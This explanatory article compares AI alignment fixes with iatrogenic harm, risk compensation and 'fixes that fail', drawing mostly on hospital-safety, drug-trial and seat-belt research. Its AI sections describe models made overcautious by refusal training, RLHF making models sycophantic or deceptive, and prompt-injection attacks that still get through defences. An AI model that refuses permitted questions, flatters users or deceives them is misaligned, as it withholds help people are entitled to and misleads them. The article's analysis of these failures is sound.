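# Iatrogenic harm and risk compensation as analogies for AI alignment fixes

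## What do the three comparisons claim about AI alignment fixes?

Alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to behave as its developers and users intend. An alignment fix is any change developers make to stop unwanted behaviour, such as training the model further, rewriting its instructions or filtering its inputs or outputs.

Other fields have long known that remedies can cause problems of their own. Doctors call harm caused by a treatment iatrogenic, even when the treatment was given correctly. Road-safety researchers study risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they are, or feel, better protected. Writers on management and systems describe the "fix that fails", which eases a problem at first but later contributes to it. Some researchers now apply these ideas to AI. Whether any of them fits depends on what an alignment fix changes, which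 in turn depends on how developers build a chat model.

### How developers make a chat model, and where fixes enter

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these weights by training the model, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training in order.

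Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers and cleans a very large body of text, then adjusts the network's weights until it predicts that text well, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it is not yet an assistant and may answer a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning makes the base model useful by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Most developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Second Key Update*, an earlier instalment of the same series of expert reports, that these ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete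 or systematically wrong. Training then pushes the model towards the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgement. Developers alternate between training and testing until the tests show the behaviour they want, so a side effect that no test covers can remain in the released model.

The developer then builds a product around the finished model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Filters, which are separate programs and often smaller models, read requests or answers and block some of them. Neither changes the model's weights, so a developer can sell the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products run on the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

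Developers can apply fixes at each of these stages, and a single release usually combines several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes filtering the training data, then fine-tuning the model towards a written statement of values that the company calls a constitution, with hired workers choosing between answers. Safety instructions in the system prompt further improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and filters guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra describes a similar range of fixes, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning and monitoring once the model is in use.

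The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists drawbacks for each kind of fix:

| Where the fix enters | What the developer does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes harmful material | Curation errors; hard to do at scale |
| RLHF | Rewards answers that people rate highly | Too much pressure for approval can make a model sycophantic (given to flattery and agreement) or deceptive |
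| Further training | Trains the model to resist known attacks | Some attacks still work |
| Further training | Suppresses a dangerous ability ("unlearning") | Other abilities can change too; the suppression may not hold |
| Around the model | Filters requests and answers | Extra computing cost; some attacks still work |
| In use | Watches users for signs of misuse | Enforcement can hinder useful safety research; some misuse is hard to detect |

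The last column includes two kinds of problem. The first is a gap in the protection, such as an attack that still works. The second is a problem that training can cause, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT‑4o update in 2025. Only the second kind is relevant to the three comparisons, which differ over what responds to the fix.

### What responds to the fix

In iatrogenic harm the treated system itself changes for the worse. The word comes from the Greek for "brought forth by a healer", and it does not imply a blunder. Aminoglycoside antibiotics can damage the kidneys of a patient who needed them and took the right dose; doctors reserve them for severe infections, where the infection is the greater danger. (The social critic Ivan Illich later stretched the term to cover what medicine does to whole societies.)

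For AI, the treated system is the model together with its instructions and filters. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of refusals so that it stops explaining how to make poisons. It stops, but it now also refuses to tell a parent which houseplants would hurt a toddler, because the training has tied refusal to the topic of poison rather than the purpose of the question. This harm occurs without anyone around the model changing their behavior. A tester could find it in an afternoon by asking the model the parent's question before and after the fix.

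Where a fix is applied affects how far such damage can spread. All of a model's behaviours draw on the same weights, so retraining aimed at one of them can shift others that the developer never thought to check. A clumsy filter can also turn the parent away, but its direct side effects are limited to what it blocks, and an engineer can switch it off.

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. For example, a driver whose new car has anti-lock brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The brakes work as designed, but following more closely offsets some of the extra safety. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car-safety rules.

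In an AI version of risk compensation, a software firm might use an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. At first, its engineers read every change the agent makes to their code. The supplier then adds a monitor that blocks destructive commands. The engineers feel safer, so they start approving changes unread and give the agent access to the customer database. Laboratory tests of the agent would show only improvement, because the new danger comes from how the engineers behave. Their choice isn't necessarily foolish, since they get more work done, much as the driver may get home sooner, and the benefit may be worth the added risk. Developers might similarly release a more capable model sooner because they trust its safeguards.

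In the "fixes that fail" pattern, a remedy later worsens the problem it was meant to solve. Kim (1999), in *Fixes That Fail*, gives the example of someone who covers a cash shortage with a credit card. The debt raises next month's payments, which widens next month's shortage, so the person uses the card again. *Fixes That Fail*, an article of the same name in the management newsletter The Systems Thinker, divides the pattern into two loops. In the quick loop, the symptom prompts a fix that relieves it. In the slow loop, the fix has consequences that make the symptom worse, which calls for more of the fix.

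Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps ignoring company rules. Whenever a customer complains, an engineer adds a line to the system prompt, and each line works when tested that day. After some months, the prompt holds 300 rules, several of which conflict, and the model follows each one less reliably. Complaints increase, so the engineer adds more lines. According to Kim, people stay in such loops because the delay hides the link between cause and effect.

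The categories can overlap, because the slow loop that brings the original problem back may run through the treated system or through people. For example, heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. This is iatrogenic harm, and it is also a fix that fails, because infections come back in a form that is harder to treat. The chatbot's refusals to answer houseplant questions are only iatrogenic harm, because they are a new problem and do not lead the chatbot back to explaining poisons.

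### Offset and backfire

Finding one of these patterns does not show that the fix was a mistake. The kidney-damaging antibiotic can still save the patient. What matters is the size of the harm next to the size of the benefit, and a simple ratio captures it. The offset is the share of a fix's direct benefit that the fix's own harms, and the reactions it provokes, cancel out:

offset = harms the fix causes ÷ harms the fix directly prevents

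Suppose a fix prevents 100 harms, as its developers expected. If it also causes 30, the offset is 0.3 and there are 70 fewer harms overall. If it causes 120, the offset is 1.2 and there are 20 more harms than there would have been without the fix. An offset above 1 is a backfire. Describing both cases only as "unintended consequences" leaves out what a developer most needs to know, which is whether the fix reduced harm overall.

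The gap between forecast and observed results is a poor measure of the offset. Suppose again that developers forecast 100 fewer harms, but observers count only 70 fewer. The fix may have prevented 100 harms and caused 30, in which case developers would need to look for side effects. Or it may have prevented 70 and caused none, which would mean that the offset is zero, the forecast was too optimistic, and developers need a stronger fix. To tell which happened, someone has to measure the harms the fix causes separately from those it prevents.

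Defences against prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, show how easily a leaky defence can be confused with an offset. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. This means the defences are leaky, but it doesn't suggest that they caused any of the attacks, so it is not evidence of an offset.

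The ratio also needs a common unit, and for AI there is no obvious one. Suppose a fix prevents 10 dangerous answers and causes 500 needless refusals. If one dangerous answer is as bad as 100 needless refusals, the benefit is 1,000 and the offset is 0.5, so the fix is worthwhile. If it is only as bad as 20, the benefit is 200 and the offset is 2.5, so the fix backfires. People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree about whether the fix is worthwhile.

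Timing also matters, especially for fixes that fail. Suppose the additions to the shop's growing list of rules prevent 50 errors every month but cause none in the first month, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 60 in the fourth. Over four months they have prevented 200 errors and caused 120, an offset of 0.6, which looks acceptable. But in the fourth month alone, the offset is 1.2. If the harm keeps growing by 20 errors a month, the cumulative offset will not reach 1 until the end of the sixth month, long after the engineer should have stopped.

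### What an analogy can supply

A comparison with medicine or road safety is useful when it suggests a mechanism that AI researchers might otherwise miss and a way to measure it. The antibiotic case suggests testing abilities that a fix was never meant to affect. The anti-lock brake case suggests monitoring the engineers as well as the agent, and the credit card case suggests checking for the original problem for months after it seems to have gone away. Experiments on AI still have to confirm each of these hypotheses.

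Fukui (2026) goes further in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, arguing that groups of interacting AI models can serve as a model system for human institutions, much as laboratory animals do for the study of disease. On this view the parallel is more than illustrative, because the same structure of constraints produces the same failures in both. Fukui, a psychiatrist, limits the claim by acknowledging that AI agents lack motives, continuity over time and bodies that suffer consequences. These limits matter for any mechanism that depends on what a patient wants or remembers. Researchers can also use a good model system to learn how a harm occurs without learning how many people it will affect.

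Above all, an analogy cannot provide a rate for AI. A hospital's rate of drug reactions is an average over particular drugs, doses and patients, and a figure for risk compensation comes from particular drivers on particular roads. There is no reason to expect the same average from a collection of training changes, prompts and filters. Harm also spreads differently, because patients vary in how they react to a drug, whereas a developer can send an altered model with the same new fault to all its users on the same day. In most cases, researchers cannot yet calculate directly how much of an AI fix's benefit is offset. They would need to know what the fix prevents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses.

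A developer can copy a model's weights, apply a fix to one copy and ask both the same questions, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave that same patient untreated. Anthropic already has much of what this comparison requires. During training it keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model with no safeguards, and for Claude Opus 5 it reports both needless refusals of harmless requests and how the model handles harmful ones. Comparing copies is a good way to find iatrogenic harm. It helps much less with risk compensation, because the test doesn't include the engineers who stop reading the agent's changes.

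## How often does medical treatment cause harm, and how did medicine find out?

Researchers estimate iatrogenic harm by studying groups of patients, and their estimates vary widely. Two well-known American studies found injuries from treatment in 3.7% and 23.6% of hospital stays, largely because they counted different things as injuries. Both relied on patients' records, and reviewing records can miss even a very large harm if it looks like the disease. For example, in the 1980s two heart drugs more than doubled the death rate among certain patients, and doctors discovered this only when a trial compared those patients with others taking a placebo.

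### Counting injuries in hospital records

The first of the two studies, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, came out of an American argument over malpractice lawsuits in which neither side knew how often hospitals injured patients. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) therefore examined 30,121 randomly chosen 1984 records from 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses and records analysts screened every record. Two doctors then independently read each of 7,743 flagged records, looking for "adverse events". An adverse event was an injury that was caused by medical care rather than by the disease, and that lengthened the hospital stay, left the patient disabled at discharge, or both.

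The team estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event. More than half of these injuries healed within a month, but 13.6% led to death. Across the state's 2.7 million discharges, that came to about 98,600 injuries and 13,500 deaths in a year. Brennan and colleagues urged caution about the death count, because many of the patients were already very ill. The count could include a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer who died after a catheter punctured a lung, even if that patient had only hours or days to live.

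The reviewers blamed negligence for only 27.6% of the adverse events. In one case that did not involve negligence, a patient needed an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries and had a stroke even though the doctors performed it properly. Cases like this are the closest medical parallel to an alignment fix that works as designed and still does damage.

Doctors often disagreed about individual cases. When a second team re-read 318 records, one team found 48 adverse events and the other found 56, but they agreed on only 35. The teams found 13 and 16 cases of negligence and agreed on only 4. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the judgments about individual patients.

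Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, did a similar review of 2,809 randomly selected admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions. Drugs accounted for 39% of the events, and surgery and other procedures for 30%. The reviewers thought better care could have prevented an adverse event in 6.8% of admissions, and a serious one in 1.0%. Seven patients died from adverse events, and one of those deaths was preventable.

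The 2018 definition was much broader than the 1991 one, so these figures do not mean that hospitals became six times as dangerous. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the 2018 definition included any unintended physical injury from care that required extra monitoring or treatment. A drug rash that cleared up after a day of antihistamines would count under that definition, but not under the 1991 one unless it also kept the patient in hospital longer.

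How much harm reviewers find also depends on how they search. Bates and colleagues used "triggers", which are entries in a record that often accompany harm. One example, from Stanford Children's Health, is a prescription for naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. It may mean that someone gave the patient too much morphine, so the reviewer reads the whole record. In another study, reviewers using a standard set of triggers found harm to one in three patients at three well-regarded hospitals. Newspapers reported that medical mistakes were ten times as common as people had thought, but a writer for the Society of Hospital Medicine called those headlines misleading. A trigger can lead a reviewer to an injury, but an injury doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

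Definitions may not explain the whole gap. Bates and colleagues classed 316 events as serious or worse, about 11 for every 100 admissions, which is still three times the 1991 rate. But some patients had more than one event, and the hospitals, patients and records all differed, so comparing the two studies can't show whether care became safer. Rates differ even between studies of similar size and design. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review, includes two studies of about 14,000 records each, with rates of 3.2% and 16.6%. The median across the eight studies it compared was 9.2%.

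Estimates of how much harm is avoidable vary for much the same reason. In *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients*, Leape, Brennan and colleagues (1991) re-examined the injuries from the New York records. The reviewers had identified a mistake in 58% of them but negligence in only 28%, since a competent doctor can make a mistake without falling below the accepted standard. Whether an injury was preventable is a separate judgement, and it changes as doctors learn how to avoid more injuries.

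The reviewers counted the harms treatments caused but not the harms they prevented, so none of these percentages is an offset. In New York, 16.1% of vascular surgery patients had an adverse event, compared with 0.6% of newborns. Surgeons still have good reason to operate on blocked arteries, because patients who need such surgery may lose a leg or die without it.

### Problems that appear after approval

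New drugs go through trials before doctors can prescribe them widely, so safety problems that emerge later show how much those trials miss. Downing and colleagues counted such problems in a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA. According to the BMJ, they followed 222 new medicines, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010, until February 2017. KQED reported that nearly a third turned out to have a major safety problem, which took a median of 4.2 years to come to light. The most common result was a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label.

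The size and length of drug trials help explain the delay. The same research group had earlier found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 5,000, there is about an 82% chance that no such injury will occur in a trial that gives it to 1,000 people. A six-month trial also cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop.

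In a more recent study, the result depends heavily on what counts as a safety problem. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. But most of these actions were additions to the label's ordinary list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. If only boxed warnings, public safety alerts and withdrawals count, the total falls to at most 12 drugs, or 23%.

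Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions were more common when the FDA had required a drug's follow-up studies to include safety analyses (12 of 13 drugs) than when it had not (24 of 39). They suggest that closer study may have uncovered more problems, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of drugs it was already worried about.

The denominator in both counts is the number of drugs, so neither gives a patient's chance of being harmed. A new warning on a widely used drug counts the same as one on a rarely used drug, and either drug may still do far more good than harm.

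### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The FDA often bases early approvals on surrogate measures, which are easy to track and stand in for the outcome that matters. For example, a cancer trial may track whether tumours shrink because waiting to see who lives longer would take years. The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats.

A heart attack can scar the heart and disturb its electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts too early. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors knew that such beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that kills within minutes. They reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well, as doctors could confirm with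 a Holter monitor, a wearable heart-rhythm recorder.

The FDA approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also came to use them for extra heartbeats that caused no symptoms. In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) cited the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

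The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. It began in June 1987 with patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine). A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients, whose treatment had succeeded by the surrogate measure, entered the main trial, where investigators randomly assigned each to either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

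In April 1989, after an average of ten months, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The final analysis, summarised in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, covered slightly more patients and separated the deaths by cause:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
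|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Other heart deaths | 17 (2.3%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs therefore caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them, and most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators went on testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths in that group too, according to the trial record on Veeva.

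An ordinary doctor had little chance of noticing the harm. With 20 such patients, a doctor would lose on average 1.7 of them in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without. Everyone feared sudden death after a heart attack, so each death looked like the result of the disease, while the Holter recordings kept showing improvement. Fainting, heart failure and new non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in the two groups, so they gave no warning either.

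Extra beats did predict death, but treating a predictor of death does not necessarily prevent it. A scarred heart may produce both extra beats and fatal arrhythmias, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the scar and its dangers in place. A drug can also affect the heart in ways that a count of extra beats does not measure. The investigators could not say exactly how encainide and flecainide killed people. Maloney pointed out that beta blockers, another class of drugs, improved survival in patients with arrhythmias after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Judging drugs by how well they suppress extra beats could therefore make a deadly drug look good and undervalue a helpful one.

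*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) reviews a dispute over how so many doctors came to trust the measure. The philosopher Jeremy Howick treats the case as a warning against relying on a plausible mechanism without a trial. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, replies that experts never agreed on what the mechanism implied. Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the link between extra beats and sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. By Holman's account, the FDA and drug companies held a conference to decide what evidence approval would require, and its industry-backed chair steered it towards accepting suppression of extra beats, which was cheaper to test than survival. The two explanations are compatible, because the mechanism was plausible enough to persuade doctors and companies had a financial reason to discourage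 closer scrutiny.

The trial also shows that a backfire can be established without measuring a treatment's benefits and harms separately. The drugs may have saved some patients from fatal arrhythmias while killing others, and the comparison with placebo gives only the net result. Because that result was more deaths, the offset must have been above 1. The drugs cannot have prevented more than the 3.5 deaths per 100 patients that occurred on placebo. If they prevented all of those, they caused all 8.3 deaths per 100 that occurred among treated patients, and the offset was about 2.4. If they prevented only one death per 100, they caused 5.8, and the offset was 5.8.

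Many measurements of AI safety are also surrogates. The harm a model does in use is much harder to observe than its refusals, so a developer may count how often it refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests. The heart trial shows that a fix can succeed on its surrogate measure in every case tested and still make the real outcome worse, though it is not evidence that these AI safety scores mislead.

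### Treatment cascades

In the heart trial, doctors mistook a drug's harm for the original disease. Doctors can also mistake a drug's harm for a new disease and prescribe another drug to treat it. Rochon and Gurwitz (1997) call this a prescribing cascade in *Optimising drug treatment for elderly people*. The term "treatment cascade" also covers treatments other than drugs.

One of their examples begins with metoclopramide, a drug for nausea and slow digestion. It blocks dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement, so some patients develop tremor or stiffness. These are also symptoms of Parkinson's disease, which is common in old age. A doctor who doesn't realize that metoclopramide is the cause may diagnose Parkinson's and prescribe levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. The patient then takes two drugs with opposing effects and faces the side effects of both, when stopping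 the metoclopramide might have been enough.

To test whether this happened in practice, researchers used records of patients aged 65 and over in New Jersey's Medicaid programme, a public health insurance scheme. The records did not show whether a Parkinson's diagnosis was wrong, so the researchers looked at who started levodopa, a drug doctors use for little else, as Gurwitz explained in a talk published as AHRQ's *The Prescribing Cascade*. Patients taking metoclopramide had about three times the odds of starting levodopa as other patients. The odds rose with the daily dose, from no clear increase at up to 10 milligrams to 3.3 times as high between 10 and 20 milligrams and 5.3 times as high above 20.

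Parkinson's disease itself could explain part of the link, since it slows digestion and might lead a doctor to prescribe metoclopramide before anyone notices a tremor. The link is stronger at higher doses, which makes a side effect the more natural explanation but doesn't rule this one out.

An odds ratio also does not show how many patients go through a cascade, because something very rare can become three times as common and still be rare. Researchers can find that number by following everyone who starts a drug. *Reducing prescribing cascades*, a review of the evidence, describes a Canadian study of older adults who began taking gabapentin or pregabalin for back pain. Both drugs can make the legs swell, and doctors often treat swelling with diuretics, which make the body shed water. Patients who took either drug were 44% more likely to start a diuretic, but the absolute increase was only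 0.7 percentage points, or 7 more patients in every 1,000.

Prescription records also miss some cascades. *Appropriateness over Numbers*, a review of drug use in older adults, mentions dementia drugs that slow the heart, which can lead a surgeon to fit a pacemaker. Because a pacemaker isn't a drug, the records show no second prescription. An AI developer could start a similar cascade by using another round of training to fix a model's new fault without asking whether the last round caused it.

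### How often trials overturn established practice

Some treatments become routine before anyone tests them properly. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or less intensive one. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues searched for reversals in JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. Vinay Prasad, the senior author, had already led a survey of the New England Journal's issues from 2001 to 2010, which listed 146 reversals.

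The new search found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, of which 396 (13%) were reversals. But 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which had no established use to reverse. Reversals made up 24% of the remaining 1,644 trials. A similar survey of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals, which is 4% of all the trials it covered and 13% of those that tested established practices.

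These figures don't measure the share of all medical treatments that don't work. Researchers seldom run trials of practices that nobody doubts, such as giving insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list. Some of the 396 reversals on that list are also unsettled. Later systematic reviews confirmed 209 of them, and the rest had only inconclusive reviews or none.

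A reversal may also involve no harm beyond wasted money and effort. One reversal that did involve further harm concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which stroke guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 5% of the patients in stockings had adverse events, against 1% of the others. If the stockings prevented no clots, any harm they caused was a net loss, and the offset has no meaningful value because there is no benefit to divide by.

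### What made the harm countable

Doctors who prescribed encainide had patients, heart recordings and years of experience, and still could not see that it was killing people. The trial added a comparison group, an outcome defined in advance and a known number of people treated. Most of the other studies had to manage without at least one of these:

| Study | Comparison group | Harm counted | Number treated |
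|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | None; doctors judged the cause of each injury | Longer stay or disability | 30,121 hospital stays |
| Bates and colleagues | None; doctors judged the cause of each injury | Injury needing extra care, or death | 2,809 admissions |
| Downing and colleagues | None | Major safety action by the regulator | 222 drugs; patients not counted |
| Metoclopramide study | Patients not taking the drug | Starting levodopa | No rate per patient treated |
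| Arrhythmia trial | Patients given a placebo | Death | 1,498 patients |

A comparison group matters most when the harm resembles something that would have happened anyway. Doctors reading records can recognise a punctured lung as an injury from treatment, but they cannot tell which of 63 cardiac patients who died while taking a drug would have lived without it. The definition of harm matters most when people compare rates, as the two hospital studies show.

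Calculating a treatment's risk requires dividing the number of injuries by the number of comparable patients treated. The trial's extra death rate cannot be applied to all 200,000 Americans who were taking the two drugs, because many of them had different heart problems from the patients in the trial. Nobody knows how many were similar enough for the rate to apply, so a national death toll cannot be calculated from the trial.

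AI developers can use an unfixed copy of the model as the comparison group, and they can count the conversations their models handle. Defining the harm is harder, because two reviewers may disagree over whether a refusal was needless, much as the Harvard reviewers disagreed over negligence. A user's screenshot of a chatbot's absurd refusal is like a single case report. It proves that the fault can occur, but not whether it affects one conversation in ten or one in a million.

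## Do people cancel out safety measures by taking more risks?

Some drivers respond to protection by taking more risks, but the best road-safety studies suggest that this cancels only part of the benefit. American seat-belt laws cut deaths among people in cars and had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The claim that riskier driving cancels the whole benefit comes mainly from a 1975 study whose author now calls it primitive. The evidence that risk-taking cancels part of the benefit is fairly good for anti-lock brakes and weak for bicycle helmets.

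### Peltzman's forecast

In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. In a 1975 study, Peltzman tested whether the devices had saved that many lives.

Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without regulation, using a method described by Vrolix (2006) in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. He took American data from 1947 to 1972 and related the death rate before regulation to alcohol, speed, income, the number of young drivers, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then projected that relationship into the years after regulation. Actual deaths were about as high as the forecast,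 so he concluded that regulation had not lowered the death rate.

That result alone could mean that the devices didn't work, but Peltzman also found more pedestrian deaths and more accidents that damaged only property, which ineffective devices would not have caused. He concluded that the devices did protect people in cars, and that drivers responded with more "driving intensity", his term for speed, thrills and carelessness.

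Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash. Hurrying now adds half as much to his risk of death, so he drives faster and has 30% more crashes. His risk of death is 0.5 × 1.3, or 65% of what it was. The belt removed 50 points of his original risk and his faster driving added back 15, an offset of 0.3. He would have to crash twice as often to cancel his own benefit. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they face 30% more crashes.

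Peltzman's theory predicts that drivers will use up some of their extra safety, but not how much. He estimated from the data that they used up all of it, and that estimate depended on his forecast. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, he later called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed in such a study to redo it. He still believes that drivers respond to protection, and says he never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt.

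The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He proposed that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to maintain it. If a safer car lowers the risk a driver feels below that target, he drives more dangerously until it returns to the target. Under this theory, only measures that change the target, such as rewards for drivers who avoid accidents, can have a lasting effect. In the seat-belt example, Wilde would expect the driver to crash twice as often.

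Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. According to Vrolix, deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, then accident rates returned to their old level over about a year. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when a road feels dangerous, but weaker evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk, because drivers would also have relaxed as they got used to the new side of the road. Critics add that Wilde never explained how to measure anyone's target, which makes his theory hard to test.

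### Early replies to Peltzman

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Peltzman estimated lives saved by subtracting actual deaths from predicted ones, so any error in the prediction produced an equal error in his estimate.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used overall death rates without allowing for the types of vehicle involved. If motorcycling becomes more popular, for example, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers behave as before. When Robertson adjusted the model for cars and motorcycles, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths among people in cars and left pedestrian deaths unchanged.

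Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, including the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of riskier driving in the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase in these deaths was much too small to cancel the fall in deaths inside cars.

Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. In the early 1990s, Garbacz published further studies, of New Zealand and the United States, which suggested that people do compensate. These conflicting results from one researcher suggest that the answer depended heavily on the choice of data and method. To resolve the dispute, researchers needed to compare places that adopted the same safety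 measure at different times.

### What happened when American states required seat belts

New York's seat-belt law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used these staggered dates to test Peltzman's theory. They collected yearly figures on deaths and belt use for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Most of the belt-use figures came from observers' counts at road junctions.

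Researchers tested whether seat belts make people drive less carefully by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can save a driver's life in a crash, but it cannot protect someone the car hits. If belts lead to less careful driving, more people outside the car should die as belt use rises.

A simple comparison of seat belt use with deaths would mislead, because people may buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav allowed for nationwide changes and for influences such as income and traffic density, but a 10% rise in belt use was still associated with about 1% more deaths in cars and 1.6% more outside them. When they also compared each state with itself over time, which removed lasting differences between states, deaths in cars fell as belt use rose.

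The remaining problem was that a state might promote seat belts because its roads were getting worse. So Cohen and Einav used the laws as an instrument, which means something that affects deaths only by changing belt use. They argued that the timing of a law depended mostly on politics, such as a governor's priorities for the year. They first estimated that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and that laws letting police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else raised it by about 11. They then used only these increases to explain deaths.

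By this estimate, a 10% rise in belt use cut deaths in cars by about 1.3%. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists fell by about 0.4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Einav suspected that earlier studies, including Garbacz's later ones, had found compensation because they did not account for people's tendency to buckle up when they expect danger.

The study found no significant compensation, but there may still have been some. The margin of error around the 0.4% fall runs from a fall of nearly 3% to a rise of about 2%. Suppose the true figure was a 2% rise, and careless driving raised deaths in cars by the same percentage. For total deaths in cars to fall by 1.3%, belts must then have directly prevented about 3.3% of them. Careless driving would have cancelled 2 of those 3.3 points, an offset of 0.6. This is an extreme reading of the data, but it shows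 that the study is much stronger evidence against a full offset for people in cars than against a partial one.

Cohen and Einav did find one result that looked like compensation. When they related deaths directly to the laws, the stricter laws were associated with about 8% more deaths among people outside cars in one version of the analysis. The association disappeared in another version, and they doubted that riskier driving was the cause.

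In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the study with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. The stricter laws cut deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, and most versions of the analysis showed no effect on deaths outside them. One exception was that when larger states were given more weight, upgrading a weak law to a strict one was usually associated with more deaths outside cars.

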